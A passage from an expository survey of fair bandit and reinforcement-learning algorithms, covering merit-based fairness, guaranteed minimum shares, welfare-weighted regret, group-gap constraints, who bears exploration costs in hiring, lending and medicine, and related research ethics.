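Faw and colleagues instead propose hiring from each group in turn. This brings the groups' shares close together, so the bias scales all the ratings by nearly the same factor and the better group looks better again. With the starting committee above, B overtakes A after about 340 hires. After each phase, the algorithm drops any group whose average rating trails the leader's by more than a set limit, which halves each time.

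Learning is still slow because the ratings shrink the real differences between options. With ten equally represented groups, the differences look ten times smaller, so detecting them takes about 100 times as many observations. Faw and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, even one that knows the exact bias.

Their guarantee also requires a known number of rounds and a modest initial imbalance. Ignoring constants, no group can start with more members than the logarithm of the number of hires, which is about 10 for 20,000 hires, so the theorem may not cover a committee that starts with 100 members from one group. The model also assumes that everyone hired stays on the committee. The algorithm eventually drops every group it estimates to be worse, so it suits groups defined by skills much better than groups defined by race or sex. Faw and colleagues acknowledge that it is problematic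 to assume that average performance differs between groups of the latter kind, and suggest a contextual model as future work.

### When groups truly differ

Efficiency and equal treatment go together when two groups are identical. Komiyama and Noda warn that these goals would often conflict if the groups differed, and that low regret would then not show that hiring was fair.

Slivkins shows that in a plain bandit problem, a good learner chooses a worse option only on the order of ln(T)/Δ² times, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the difference in average reward. That is why B, with its 60% success rate, received only about 310 of the 10,000 jobs. Many of B's workers would have succeeded, but the learner had no way to identify them.

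A contextual learner can pick out strong individuals, but small differences in averages can still produce large differences in hiring. If skill follows a normal distribution in each group and group B's average is half a standard deviation lower, an employer that hires only people two standard deviations above group A's average will hire 2.3% of group A and 0.6% of group B. More data would not narrow the gap, and an exploration bonus would fade as the employer became sure of its estimates.

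Whether this outcome is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. The standard in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* permits it, even if past injustice caused the difference in performance, while demographic parity would require equal acceptance rates. The employer may also be unable to tell whether workers from B perform worse or its own managers rate them too harshly. In either case, the UCB rule hires from B less and less often.

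## Fair-bandit and fair reinforcement-learning algorithms

An employer that wants more than low regret can use a fair bandit, a bandit algorithm that must also satisfy a stated fairness condition. Researchers have proposed many such conditions, but only some make the agent collect more data on a neglected group.

Papers also differ in the role that groups play. In some, the groups are the options, as when an employer decides whether to hire from group A or group B. In others, they are the people served, as when a hospital picks a treatment for each patient who arrives. The hospital doesn't choose which groups its patients come from, but it can give up on a treatment that would have suited one of those groups.

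### Never favouring a worse group over a better one

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) treats each group as an option. Its condition, meritocratic fairness, lets an algorithm choose one group with higher probability than another only if the first group's true average reward is higher. The probability that this holds in every round must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 5%.

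The learner doesn't know the true averages, so it has to choose two groups equally often until it has enough data to tell which is better. A greedy employer can break this rule as soon as it acts on a lucky first hire. UCB can break it too, because it may give the next job to a group it has little data on, without proof that the group is better.

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, works with confidence intervals. Suppose workers from groups A, B and C succeed 80%, 65% and 40% of the time, and δ is 5%. The employer keeps an interval around each group's observed success rate, with a half-width of

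√( ln(π²(t + 1)² / 3δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of hires from that group and t is the number of rounds so far. Two groups are linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In each round, the employer finds the group with the highest upper limit and draws lots among all the groups chained to it. It permanently drops the others.

After about 214 hires from each group, the half-width is 20 percentage points. If the observed rates equal the true ones, A's interval runs from 60% to 100% and C's from 20% to 60%, so the employer can be confident that A is better than C. But B's interval, from 45% to 85%, overlaps both. B might be as good as A, so it must get as many jobs as A, and C might be as good as B, so it must get as many jobs as B. The employer therefore has to keep hiring from all three equally.

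After about 615 hires from each group, the half-width is 12.5 points, B's interval separates from C's, and the employer drops C. A's and B's intervals separate when the half-width reaches 7.5 points, after about 1,860 hires from each, and the employer hires only from A from then on.

This condition makes the agent collect data on a neglected group. With probability at least 95%, every interval contains the true rate throughout, and in that case the employer never drops a group that is as good as the best one. Two equally good groups share the jobs equally for as long as the system runs, which low regret alone does not guarantee. A group that is worse still eventually gets no jobs.

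With k groups, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(k³T) under the fairness condition, compared with √(kT) for the best algorithms without it, so with ten groups it is about ten times higher. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair algorithm cannot avoid the dependence on k³. In their hardest case, the possible averages are spaced 1/(3k) apart, each group's average is one of two neighbouring values, and any two neighbouring groups have a one-in-four chance of having the same average. A learner needs about k² results from a group to tell which of the two values is its average. Until then, a fair learner must choose all k groups equally often, which takes about k³ rounds.

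Joseph and colleagues also consider applicants with individual features. They assume that each group sends one applicant per round and has its own formula linking features to repayment. If the formulas are linear, the fair algorithm's regret grows only polynomially with the number of features. For other formulas it can grow exponentially, for example if applicants repay only when they meet every item on a hidden list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

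A follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), drops the assumption of one applicant per group and compares individuals in a pool with any mix of groups. While everyone in the pool is chained, a group with a tenth of the applicants gets about a tenth of the hires. This keeps the algorithm from neglecting a small group, but it still collects little data about that group.

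Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study a platform that chooses which of several creators (the options) to show to each viewer. The fairness condition must hold for every possible viewer, including types who have not yet appeared. With linear rewards and some standard assumptions, this raises the best achievable regret over T rounds from the order of log T to log² T, which is about 14 times higher over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The extra regret again comes from having to choose at random while the creators' ranking is uncertain.

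### Fairness over long-term rewards

In reinforcement learning, decisions can affect later options. An employer, for example, might accept lower output now to build a better applicant pool later. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) therefore applies the fairness condition to long-term value. In any state, an agent may favour one action over another only if the favoured action has the higher expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

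They prove that this can take an impractically long time, using a variant of the combination lock in which the wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give 0.5 or 1. Until the agent has seen the last state, it cannot tell whether the two actions are equally valuable, so it must choose between them with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row to reach the last one, which takes about a million steps on average. If the last state gives 0.5, the actions are equally valuable and the agent must keep choosing at random forever.

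With k actions, the number of steps grows as kⁿ. Standard algorithms without the fairness condition need only polynomially many steps, because they can deliberately head for states they have not seen. The condition forbids this, even when a neglected group does its best work in the unseen state.

Jabbari and colleagues consider two ways to relax the rule. One of them, approximate-choice fairness, lets the agent choose a worse action with a probability that exceeds that of a better action by a small amount, α. With α = 0.1, the agent can move forward 55% of the time, but it still needs about 190,000 steps on average to reach the end of the chain, and this average grows exponentially with the number of states.

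Approximate-action fairness instead lets the agent favour one action over another whose long-term value is at most α higher. Fair-E³, an algorithm that meets this condition, chooses actions at random in each unfamiliar state until it can reliably estimate every action's long-term value there. In familiar states, it considers only actions whose estimated long-term value is within α of the best. It uses these actions to head for an unfamiliar state if it has a good enough chance of reaching one, and otherwise to collect reward.

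Fair-E³'s running time is polynomial in the number of states but contains the factor k^(1/(1 − γ)), where k is the number of actions and γ is the value of a reward in the next step relative to the same reward now. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues prove that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable, so even the relaxed condition is practical only for an agent that does not look far ahead.

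Fair-E³ has to learn about each group before it can favour one, so it explores. But the relaxed condition, approximate-action fairness, no longer guarantees that equally good groups share the jobs. Any optimal policy satisfies it, including one that always picks the same group of the two.

### Guaranteed minimum shares

A simpler condition guarantees each group a fixed minimum share of the choices, regardless of the agent's estimates. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) again treats the groups as the options. It requires that after any number of rounds t, the agent has chosen group i at least rᵢ × t times, rounded down, where rᵢ is the group's guaranteed share. If any group is behind its guarantee by more than a set tolerance, the paper's algorithm, Fair-Learn, chooses the group that is furthest behind. Otherwise, it chooses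 using any ordinary bandit algorithm.

Like epsilon-greedy exploration, a 5% floor prevents lock-in even if the underlying algorithm is greedy. In the earlier example, where the success rates are 50% for A and 60% for B, a greedy employer abandons B with probability 2/3. With the floor, B gets at least 50 hires in the first 1,000 rounds and 500 in the first 10,000. The chance that B's average is still below 50% is about 6% after 50 results and less than one in 300,000 after 500. Once B's average recovers, the greedy employer returns to B. A 1% floor would also work, but it would take five times as long.

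The floor's drawback is that it is permanent. The table compares three rules for the groups with success rates of 80%, 65% and 40%, again assuming that observed rates match the true rates.

| Rule | Hires from B, out of 10,000 | Hires from C, out of 10,000 | Regret after 10,000 hires | Regret after 1,000,000 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 490 | 93 | 110 | 240 |
| Chained intervals (FairBandits) | 1,860 | 615 | 525 | 525 |
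| UCB with a 5% floor | 500 | 500 | 275 | 27,500 |

FairBandits has the highest regret at first, but its regret stops growing once only A is left. With the floor, regret grows linearly because the employer keeps giving 10% of its jobs to groups it knows are worse.

Patil and colleagues argue that an algorithm should be compared with the best policy that also respects the floor. Regret measured this way eventually stops growing when UCB makes the remaining choices. In this example, the guaranteed hires provide all the exploration UCB needs after about 80,000 rounds, and the expected loss beyond that caused by the floor stays below 2.4 successes in total. Whether to count the loss caused by the floor itself depends on the floor's purpose. A permanent floor is wasteful if it is only meant to correct mistakes. When the aim is to guarantee access, as in Patil and colleagues' example of showing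 housing advertisements to both men and women, the loss is accepted in return for that access.

*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) extends minimum rates to cases where the agent sees features before choosing. The minimum applies to each option's overall probability of selection, so an employer could make the guaranteed hires from B only when B's candidate looks especially strong. The employer gives up less reward this way but learns less about B's typical members.

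A minimum share can also arise as a side effect of another condition. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the algorithm to give people with similar features similar chances of getting each of two options. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best cutoff is 0.5, and the chance of acceptance may change by at most 20 percentage points for every 0.1 difference in score. The chance then rises gradually from zero at a score of 0.25 to 100% at 0.75, and an applicant who scores 0.4 has a 30% chance.

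Xue and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both options keep a positive overall selection rate. The random choices near the cutoff produce data varied enough for a greedy algorithm to learn well when features are continuous. But the agent never accepts applicants who score below 0.25, so the condition doesn't help a group that the agent rates far below the cutoff.

Regret, measured against the best policy that meets the condition, also rises quickly with the number of features, d. It grows roughly as √T for up to three features and as T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for four or more. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is about 32,000 with five features, compared with 1,000 with three or fewer.

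### Giving more weight to the worst-off rounds

Ordinary regret adds up rewards, so a few people who fare very badly at the start of a clinical trial hardly affect it. Another group of papers changes the measure itself. In these papers each round is a person, such as a patient, and the options are treatments. If mₜ is the expected reward of the person in round t, the p-mean is

( (m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T )^(1/p)

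and p-mean regret is the reward of the best treatment minus this figure. With p = 1, it is the ordinary average regret. Lower values of p give more weight to people who do badly. As p approaches zero, the p-mean becomes the geometric mean, and economists call the result Nash welfare. As p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose three patients have an expected benefit of 0.8 and a fourth has 0.2. The p-mean is 0.65 when p is 1, 0.57 as p approaches 0, and 0.46 when p is −1. If the best treatment has an expected benefit of 0.8, regret rises from 0.15 to 0.34 as p falls from 1 to −1.

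The UCB rule can do very badly by this measure. Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, recount an earlier example with two treatments, one worth 1 and the other worth (2e)^(−T), which is almost zero. If the rule is certain to give the bad treatment to just one patient, the geometric mean for all T patients falls to 1/(2e), or about 0.18, even if every other patient gets the good treatment.

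Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, avoids this by first trying all the treatments repeatedly in random order, so no early patient is certain to get a bad one. Once at least one treatment has a clearly positive average and enough data, it switches to UCB. When p is between 0 and 1, p-mean regret shrinks as √(k/T), where k is the number of treatments, which is nearly the best possible rate. When p is negative, the guarantee weakens to k^((|p|+1)/2)/√T.

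Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026) found in *Price of Fairness in Bandits* that, for p below −1, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about k^(|p|/2)/√T. With ten treatments and p = −3, that is about ten times the usual √(k/T), so a trial would need roughly 100 times as many patients to reach the same regret. Welfarist-UCB's guarantee would require ten times as many patients as that.

The 2026 paper's algorithm, UCB-HARE, comes close to the limit by exploring unevenly. It puts the treatments in random order and tries the r-th one in proportion to 1/r, so it quickly gathers a lot of data on a few of them. Once it finds a treatment that is reliably better than nothing, it combines each risky trial with a chance of receiving that treatment. This keeps every later patient's expected benefit well above zero while the search continues.

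Neither algorithm uses group membership. If a treatment works less well for a minority, the formula still uses the average for everyone, so the algorithm could settle on a treatment that suits only the majority. If the formula were applied to hiring, with groups as the options and hires as the rounds, it would protect the employer from its worst hires but do nothing for applicants the employer never considers. Both papers also assume that no option has a negative average reward, which is reasonable for treatments that have passed safety tests but not for loans that may lose money.

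### Limits on the gap between groups

Some algorithms directly limit the difference in outcomes between the groups they serve. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) consider a health service that decides when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. In their data, women collected prescriptions more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise the overall collection rate widened the gap.

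Their algorithm learns from old records without sending any new messages. It maximizes the average reward while limiting the gap between the groups to at most ε, which could be set to the gap under the old policy. If the gap exceeds ε during training, the algorithm increases the weight on rewards for the worse-off group and reduces it for the other, for example to 1.3 and 0.7. Guo and colleagues warn that a negative second weight would train the algorithm to harm the better-off group, so they suggest capping the adjustment.

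The records show only what happened at the time each reminder actually went out. The algorithm fills the gaps with a doubly robust estimator, which takes a model's prediction and adds a correction:

(new probability / old probability) × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

Suppose the old policy had a 20% chance of messaging a patient in the morning and the new one has a 60% chance. If the model predicted a 50% chance of collection and the patient did collect, the correction is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Like other forms of reweighting, this method makes no correction for types of patient whom the old policy never messaged in the morning.

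*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, an algorithm that also learns from old records and lets users write their own fairness conditions. It chooses a candidate policy, tests it on separate data, and reports finding no solution if it cannot confirm that the policy is fair. The chance that it returns an unfair policy is no higher than a limit the user sets. Metevier and colleagues tested it on a tutoring system, loan approvals and predictions of reoffending, and it performed about as well as other bandit algorithms. Guo and colleagues object that it can be too cautious and that its search method is hard to use on large datasets.

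Small groups are the most likely to trigger a refusal. With 10,000 records from one group and 50 from the other, and a success rate of about 50% in each, the margin of error for the gap is about 14 percentage points. An algorithm therefore could not confirm that the gap is below 10 points even if the records showed no gap.

The user at least learns from a refusal that more data are needed, but neither algorithm can collect them. One NeurIPS reviewer of the RobinHood paper (2019) asked why the algorithm did not fall back on choosing at random, which would automatically satisfy some fairness conditions. Choosing at random would also produce some of the missing data.

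Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, study an agent that can keep learning as it chooses among classifiers, which may be statistical models, language models or human experts. The people being classified belong to two groups. Each classifier's value is its accuracy, minus λ times the gap between the two groups' rates of positive results, minus the cost of using it. The agent uses Thompson sampling, with separate draws for accuracy and for each group's positive rate.

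One version of their regret bound contains the term λ²/π, where π is the smaller group's share of the people served. This term is 2λ² if the groups are equal in size and about 28λ² if the smaller group's share is 3.6%. The agent chooses a classifier without considering who has arrived, so 1,000 uses of a classifier produce only about 36 results for that group. If 30% of those results are positive, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a group with 500 results. The agent therefore has to try each classifier for longer to learn how it treats the smaller group.

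Uncertainty about a small group can also discourage exploration. The gap is the absolute difference between two groups' rates, so random errors tend to make it look larger. If a classifier treats both groups identically and the draw for each group's rate has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap in the draws is about 11 points. A fair classifier with little data may therefore look unfair. Kher and colleagues observed a related problem when an agent chose among language models that sorted biographies into 28 occupations. The agent sometimes tried the fairest model too rarely.

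In simulations of 50,000 rounds on seven datasets, Thompson sampling still had the lowest regret in 12 of 14 comparisons. Half of the comparisons were based only on accuracy and half only on fairness. On income data where the smallest of five racial groups made up 3.6% of people, Thompson sampling's regret for fairness was 1.5% per person, compared with 8.4% for greedy choice.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

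Merit-based conditions, like the UCB rule, can fail when managers' ratings are biased. If the ratings made the better group look worse, FairBandits would hire equally from both groups until their confidence intervals separated, and then permanently stop hiring from the better group.

Zhang and Wang prove that an attacker who changes rewards by a small total amount can make an algorithm choose unfairly in a constant fraction of rounds without changing the rate at which regret grows. Options that are almost equally good are the most vulnerable, because favouring one of them adds almost no regret. Their robust version of the algorithm explores for longer and requires stronger evidence, but the designer has to anticipate how much manipulation there will be.

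The models that treat groups as options usually assume that every group is available in every round, which is often false for a small group. If its members apply in only one round out of 50, no algorithm can hire from it in one round out of 20. The models also assume that average quality never changes. FairBandits would not detect an improvement in a group it had dropped, whereas an employer that hired a minimum share from every group eventually would.

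Kher and colleagues assume that the agent eventually learns the true outcome for everyone, whatever the classifier predicted. This assumption is plausible for a hospital predicting which patients will return within 30 days. In lending, the accuracy estimates could be distorted by selective labels, because lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve.

Meritocratic fairness also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". Because the condition never requires an employer to favour the better candidate, the employer may always choose group A's candidate when that candidate is better, but toss a coin when group B's candidate is better. The condition also compares only the choices available at one moment, so an applicant this year may have a much lower chance than an equally good applicant had last year, when the employer was still choosing at random.

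## Who bears the cost of exploration

Whether exploration helps a neglected group depends on whether its members gain from being chosen. In hiring, an exploration bonus gives more jobs to groups that an employer knows little about. A job is usually a benefit, even if the employer offers it as an experiment. In a drug trial, the same bonus would give more untested doses to the patients doctors know least about, and those patients would risk harm so that doctors could learn whether the dose works.

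### Loans that may default

A loan falls between these two cases, because it helps a borrower who repays and can harm one who defaults. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, write the value of being chosen as

e × v − (1 − e) × c

where e is the chance that things go well for the person, v is the benefit if they do and c is the harm if they don't. They developed the formula for messages that AI agents send to people who may not want them, but it also fits a loan if e is the chance of repayment.

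Suppose a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps. Borrowers then gain on average if their chance of repayment is above about 67%. If the lender needs an 80% repayment rate to break even, applicants whose chance is between 67% and 80% gain from an exploratory loan, and the lender pays for it. Below 67%, both lose. If a default were five times as harmful as a repaid loan is helpful, borrowers would need a chance of about 83% to gain, so the lender could profit from loans to applicants between 80% and 83% while those borrowers lost on average.

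One precaution is to explore only near the cutoff. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a version of epsilon-greedy exploration with this limit, for settings where wrongly accepting an applicant costs more the further they are below the cutoff. The limit also protects the riskiest borrowers, but the lender learns nothing about applicants beyond it.

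Equal treatment also becomes ambiguous, because it can mean equal rates of selection or equal burdens. If a lender makes 100 loans in each of two equally large groups, and 90% of borrowers repay in the first and 80% in the second, the groups have equal access to credit, but the first has 10 defaults and the second has 20. To equalize the defaults, the lender would have to make about half as many loans in the second group. Leshchikova and colleagues prove that, when a bad outcome is equally harmful in both groups, selection rates and burdens can both be equal only if the people selected from each group are equally likely to benefit.

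A survey of 2,499 users of a dating platform illustrates the conflict between equal contact rates and equal burdens. Women were less willing than men to hear from another user's AI agent. If a system contacted 10% of users, at equal rates for men and women, women would receive about 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men. Equalizing the unwanted contacts would mean contacting women at 70% of the rate for men.

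### When a majority makes a minority worse off

In *Exploring or Exploiting*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) asked who bears the risk when software automatically experiments on its users. They considered the question urgent because such systems could affect transport and health care, on which large populations depend. In a presentation of the paper, they called for a "fair distribution of risk".

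Raghavan and colleagues quantify this concern as minority regret, the part of a system's total regret that falls on minority users. They compare it with the regret the same algorithm would have caused if it had served only the minority. Any difference comes from the majority's presence. In this model, nobody competes for a scarce job or loan, and a fully informed system could make the best choice for everyone, so any harm comes from learning.

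Their example is a navigation app whose users are all going to the same place over one of two bridges. Suppose the app serves a million drivers, who arrive on time on 50% of trips over the better bridge and 49.9% over the other. The 950,000 majority drivers can reach only the top bridge. Of the 50,000 minority drivers, 47,500 can reach only the bottom bridge, and the other 2,500 can use either. The app's choices therefore affect only those 2,500 drivers.

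The app uses LinUCB, a version of the UCB rule for options with features, which works like ordinary UCB here. The top bridge gets about 20 times as many trips as the bottom one. With the smallest bonus that Raghavan and colleagues' theorem allows, the final bonuses are 0.008 for the top bridge and 0.034 for the bottom. That gap is far larger than the real difference of 0.001 between the bridges, so LinUCB sends nearly all 2,500 drivers over the bottom bridge. If the top bridge is better, about 2.5 more of them arrive late.

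If the app served only the minority, it would have much more data on the bottom bridge and would send the same drivers over the top. They would then be better off without the majority. If the bottom bridge is the better one, the majority's data help them instead.

Raghavan and colleagues let the difference between the bridges shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. When the top bridge is better, LinUCB's regret on the minority is of order √T in the mixed population but stays below a constant when the algorithm serves the minority alone. The reverse holds when the bottom bridge is better, with constant minority regret in the mixed population and regret of order √T for the minority alone.

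An ideal algorithm would always achieve the lower of LinUCB's two figures for minority regret, but Raghavan and colleagues prove that none can. Even after a million trips, chance would make the worse bridge look better about a third of the time. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm has average minority regret of order √T, whether or not it uses the majority's data. The lower of LinUCB's two figures stays constant as T grows, whichever bridge is better, so no algorithm can match it in both cases.

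Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges depends on the number of drivers. If the difference is fixed, drivers who have no choice of route keep supplying data on both bridges, and the app eventually learns which is better. In the long run, the majority can only help the minority. But with a difference of 0.001 and the same bonus, LinUCB would take roughly a billion trips to start preferring the better bridge. The harm per driver is tiny throughout. As explained in the section on self-correction, sufficiently varied data can let a greedy learner avoid this harm almost entirely.

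### Dividing the cost between groups

Baek and Farias study a different unfairness, one that persists in the long run. In their grouped bandit, members of several groups arrive one at a time, and each group has its own set of options. The learner uses everyone's results, so one group's trials can spare another group from repeating them.

Suppose two groups of patients, A and B, could both take a new drug that in fact does nothing. Group A's established treatment has an average benefit of 0.5 and group B's has 0.7, and doctors know both figures. If results have a standard deviation of 1, a learner with low regret needs about 2 ln(T)/Δ² trials to rule out the drug, where T is the number of patients and Δ is the difference in average benefit between the drug and the established treatment.

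For 3,000 patients, that is 64 trials for group A and 33 for group B. The loss per trial is 0.5 for a patient in group A and 0.7 for one in group B. Group A's 64 trials would also be enough to settle the question for group B, so the plan with the smallest total loss is to test the drug only on group A. Group B then benefits from the results without any loss, while group A is no better off than if it had learned alone.

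UCB produces this plan without using any information about who is disadvantaged. It gives the drug to patients in group A whenever the drug's upper confidence bound exceeds 0.5, but to patients in group B only when the bound exceeds 0.7. Every trial in group A lowers the bound, so it rarely exceeds 0.7.

Baek and Farias prove that this is a general problem when each group has a fixed set of options. Under any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best option is worst gains nothing from sharing data. However, the groups' interests don't always conflict. If the new drug were the best treatment for group A, its patients would take it anyway, and group B would benefit from their results without making them worse off.

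As a remedy, Baek and Farias use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950 for dividing the gains from cooperation. A group's gain is the regret it would have had alone minus its regret with shared data. The rule maximizes the product of these gains, so it never selects a plan that leaves a group with no gain if another plan benefits every group. Nash proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that groups in identical positions gain equally and that no group could gain more without another gaining less.

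In the example, let b be the number of trials in group B, out of 64. Each trial in B spares group A a loss of 0.5, so A's gain is 0.5b. Group B would have lost 22.9 on its own and now loses 0.7 per trial, so its gain is 22.9 − 0.7b. The product of the two gains is largest when b = 22.9/1.4, or about 16. The table compares this plan with the alternatives.

| Plan | Trials in A | Trials in B | Regret of A | Regret of B | Total regret |
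|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 64 | 33 | 32.0 | 22.9 | 54.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 64 | 0 | 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 48 | 16 | 23.9 | 11.4 | 35.3 |
| Lowest regret for the worse-off group | 37 | 27 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 37.4 |

Nash bargaining raises total regret by about 10% here, and both groups do much better than they would alone. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, recalculates each group's fair share of the trials as data arrive. If a patient's group has done less than its share, the algorithm gives the patient an option that still needs testing. Otherwise, it makes the greedy choice. Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 rounds with the same average rewards, but with all three unknown to the learner. Under ordinary UCB, group B's regret almost stopped growing after about 200 rounds. PF-UCB spread the regret between the groups and raised the total by only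 4.7%.

How much fairness reduces the total gain from sharing data depends on which options the groups have in common. When Baek and Farias gave each group a 50% chance of access to each of ten options, Nash bargaining typically lost 7% of that gain with three groups and 1.5% with 50. When one group had access to every option and the others to only two each, the typical loss was 33% with three groups and 52% with 50.

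### Warfarin doses

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner. The best dose for one patient can be up to ten times the best dose for another, and a wrong dose can be dangerous. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, for whom doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The three options were low, medium and high doses. The table shows each group's long-run regret as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of patients. The dataset's three racial groups appear only as A, B and C.

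| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |

Compared with learning alone, the policy with the lowest total regret cuts regret by more than 90% for races A and B, but by only 10% for race C. Nash bargaining cuts C's regret by 31%, and total regret across the three races rises by just 1%. Most of the extra regret falls on race B. The change is smaller for age groups, where patients under 70 gain only slightly.

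These figures come from calculations with a simplified model of the records, not from a trial in which an algorithm chose doses. They are also group totals, so race C's regret may be high partly because it has many patients. The fair policy also requires data on each patient's race. Two patients with the same medical features could have different chances of receiving an exploratory dose because of their race, which a hospital might find hard to justify even if the purpose is to share the risk.

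### Protecting the worst-off group

The last plan in the table for the two-group example follows another standard, which is to minimize the regret of whichever group has the most. Blanchard and Goyal (2025) develop an algorithm for this standard, Col-UCB, in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*. In their model, every group chooses an option in every round and sees the results of all the others.

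Col-UCB identifies the options that might still be the best for some group. It then divides the testing of those options among the groups so that the least-tested option gets as much data as possible, while limiting how much any group can expect to lose in a round. This limit falls as data accumulate. A group that already has a much better option therefore does less of the testing. Blanchard and Goyal prove that the worst-off group's regret is as low as any algorithm can guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors.

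If 100 groups choose among the same ten options for 10,000 rounds, sharing reduces each group's worst-case regret from about 316 to 32, ignoring constants. The benefit can be much smaller when groups have only some options in common, since testing another group's options may mean giving up a good one. Suppose every set of options has at least N groups per option that can help test it. If N is at least √T, the worst-off group's regret is about T^(2/3)/N^(1/3). Over 10,000 rounds, regret is about 100 with 100 groups per option, which is no better than a group with a few options could do alone, and halving it takes 800 groups per option.

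The two standards can also differ on how much a group should give up for others. Nash bargaining compares each group's result with what it could have achieved alone. Minimizing the highest regret does not, so it can require a group with an easy problem to accept regret it would otherwise have avoided.

### Consent and the cost of not exploring

Dividing the burden of exploration fairly between groups does not settle whether an agent may experiment on people at all. Discussions of that question usually start with the *Belmont Report* (1979), in which a US national commission set out three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Bird and colleagues applied these principles to automated exploration.

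Respect for persons normally requires that people take part in research voluntarily and with adequate information. A driver whom an app sends over a little-used bridge does not know about the experiment. A borrower agrees to a loan but may not know that the lender expects a default and wants to see what happens. The Belmont Report uses prisoners as an example of people who might agree under pressure. A loan applicant whom every other lender has turned down is under similar but milder pressure.

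Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers*, replies that asking for consent to each experiment is usually impractical when companies run them continuously. Google was already running more than 10,000 a year by 2016. Meyer also argues that assigning people to different treatments is normally unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one is better. Medical ethicists call the absence of such evidence equipoise. In Meyer's view, an experiment also doesn't normally violate people's autonomy unless they had a right to make the choice themselves. Applicants have no right to choose a lender's decision rule, so on this view a lender that accepts some of them at random does not violate their autonomy.

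Bandit algorithms fit the condition of equipoise poorly, because they often keep exploring after the evidence has begun to favour one option. In the earlier hiring example, there was only about a 5% chance that group B was better, yet the UCB rule could still choose it another 154 times. If A and B were treatments, a trial committee would probably stop the trial much sooner. Workers hired through the same continued exploration would not object to it.

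Exploration also often burdens some people for the benefit of others. Raghavan and colleagues describe it as a burden that future users impose on the present one. Dividing this burden equally between groups does not help the individual patient who received the wrong dose. According to Meyer, the rules for academic research address this by requiring that the risks be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and usually that the subjects consent.

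The Belmont Report says some people need protection "even to the point of excluding them" from harmful activities. But if researchers exclude a group from every trial, doctors have to treat its members using data from other people. The commission recognized this problem for children. It accepted that better treatment of childhood diseases can justify research on children, even if the children who take part do not benefit, but it left open how much risk is acceptable.

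The commission also pointed out that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and that routine practices sometimes turn out to be dangerous. In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Meyer describes an "A/B illusion", the tendency to see risk in an experiment comparing two practices but not in imposing one of them, untested, on everyone. Meyer argues that the experiment is sometimes the more ethical choice, even without consent.

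People harmed by a lack of exploration are harder to identify than people harmed by exploration. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants a year from a group because it believes that half of them would default, when in fact 80% would repay. If it accepted 20 of them at random, about four would default, but the other 16 or so would repay, which would show that the lender had probably greatly overestimated the default rate. The four who defaulted would appear in the lender's records, and some might complain. If the lender accepts nobody, it turns away 800 people a year who would have repaid, and it has no record of which applicants they were.

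This comparison supports some exploration, but it doesn't justify leaving the four borrowers to bear the cost. The lender could cancel the debts of people who default on exploratory loans, which would reduce c in the formula for the value of being chosen and make the loan much closer to a pure benefit. However, it would have to keep the policy secret until borrowers had repaid or defaulted. If they knew about it in advance, some might stop paying, and the lender would learn little about whether they would repay an ordinary loan.

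## Tests on past hiring and lending records

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) looked through surveys of the recruitment industry and found no company that screened applicants with a bandit algorithm. They therefore built such an algorithm and tested it with a replay, running it on a company's old applications to see whom it would have interviewed.

### The company and the two models

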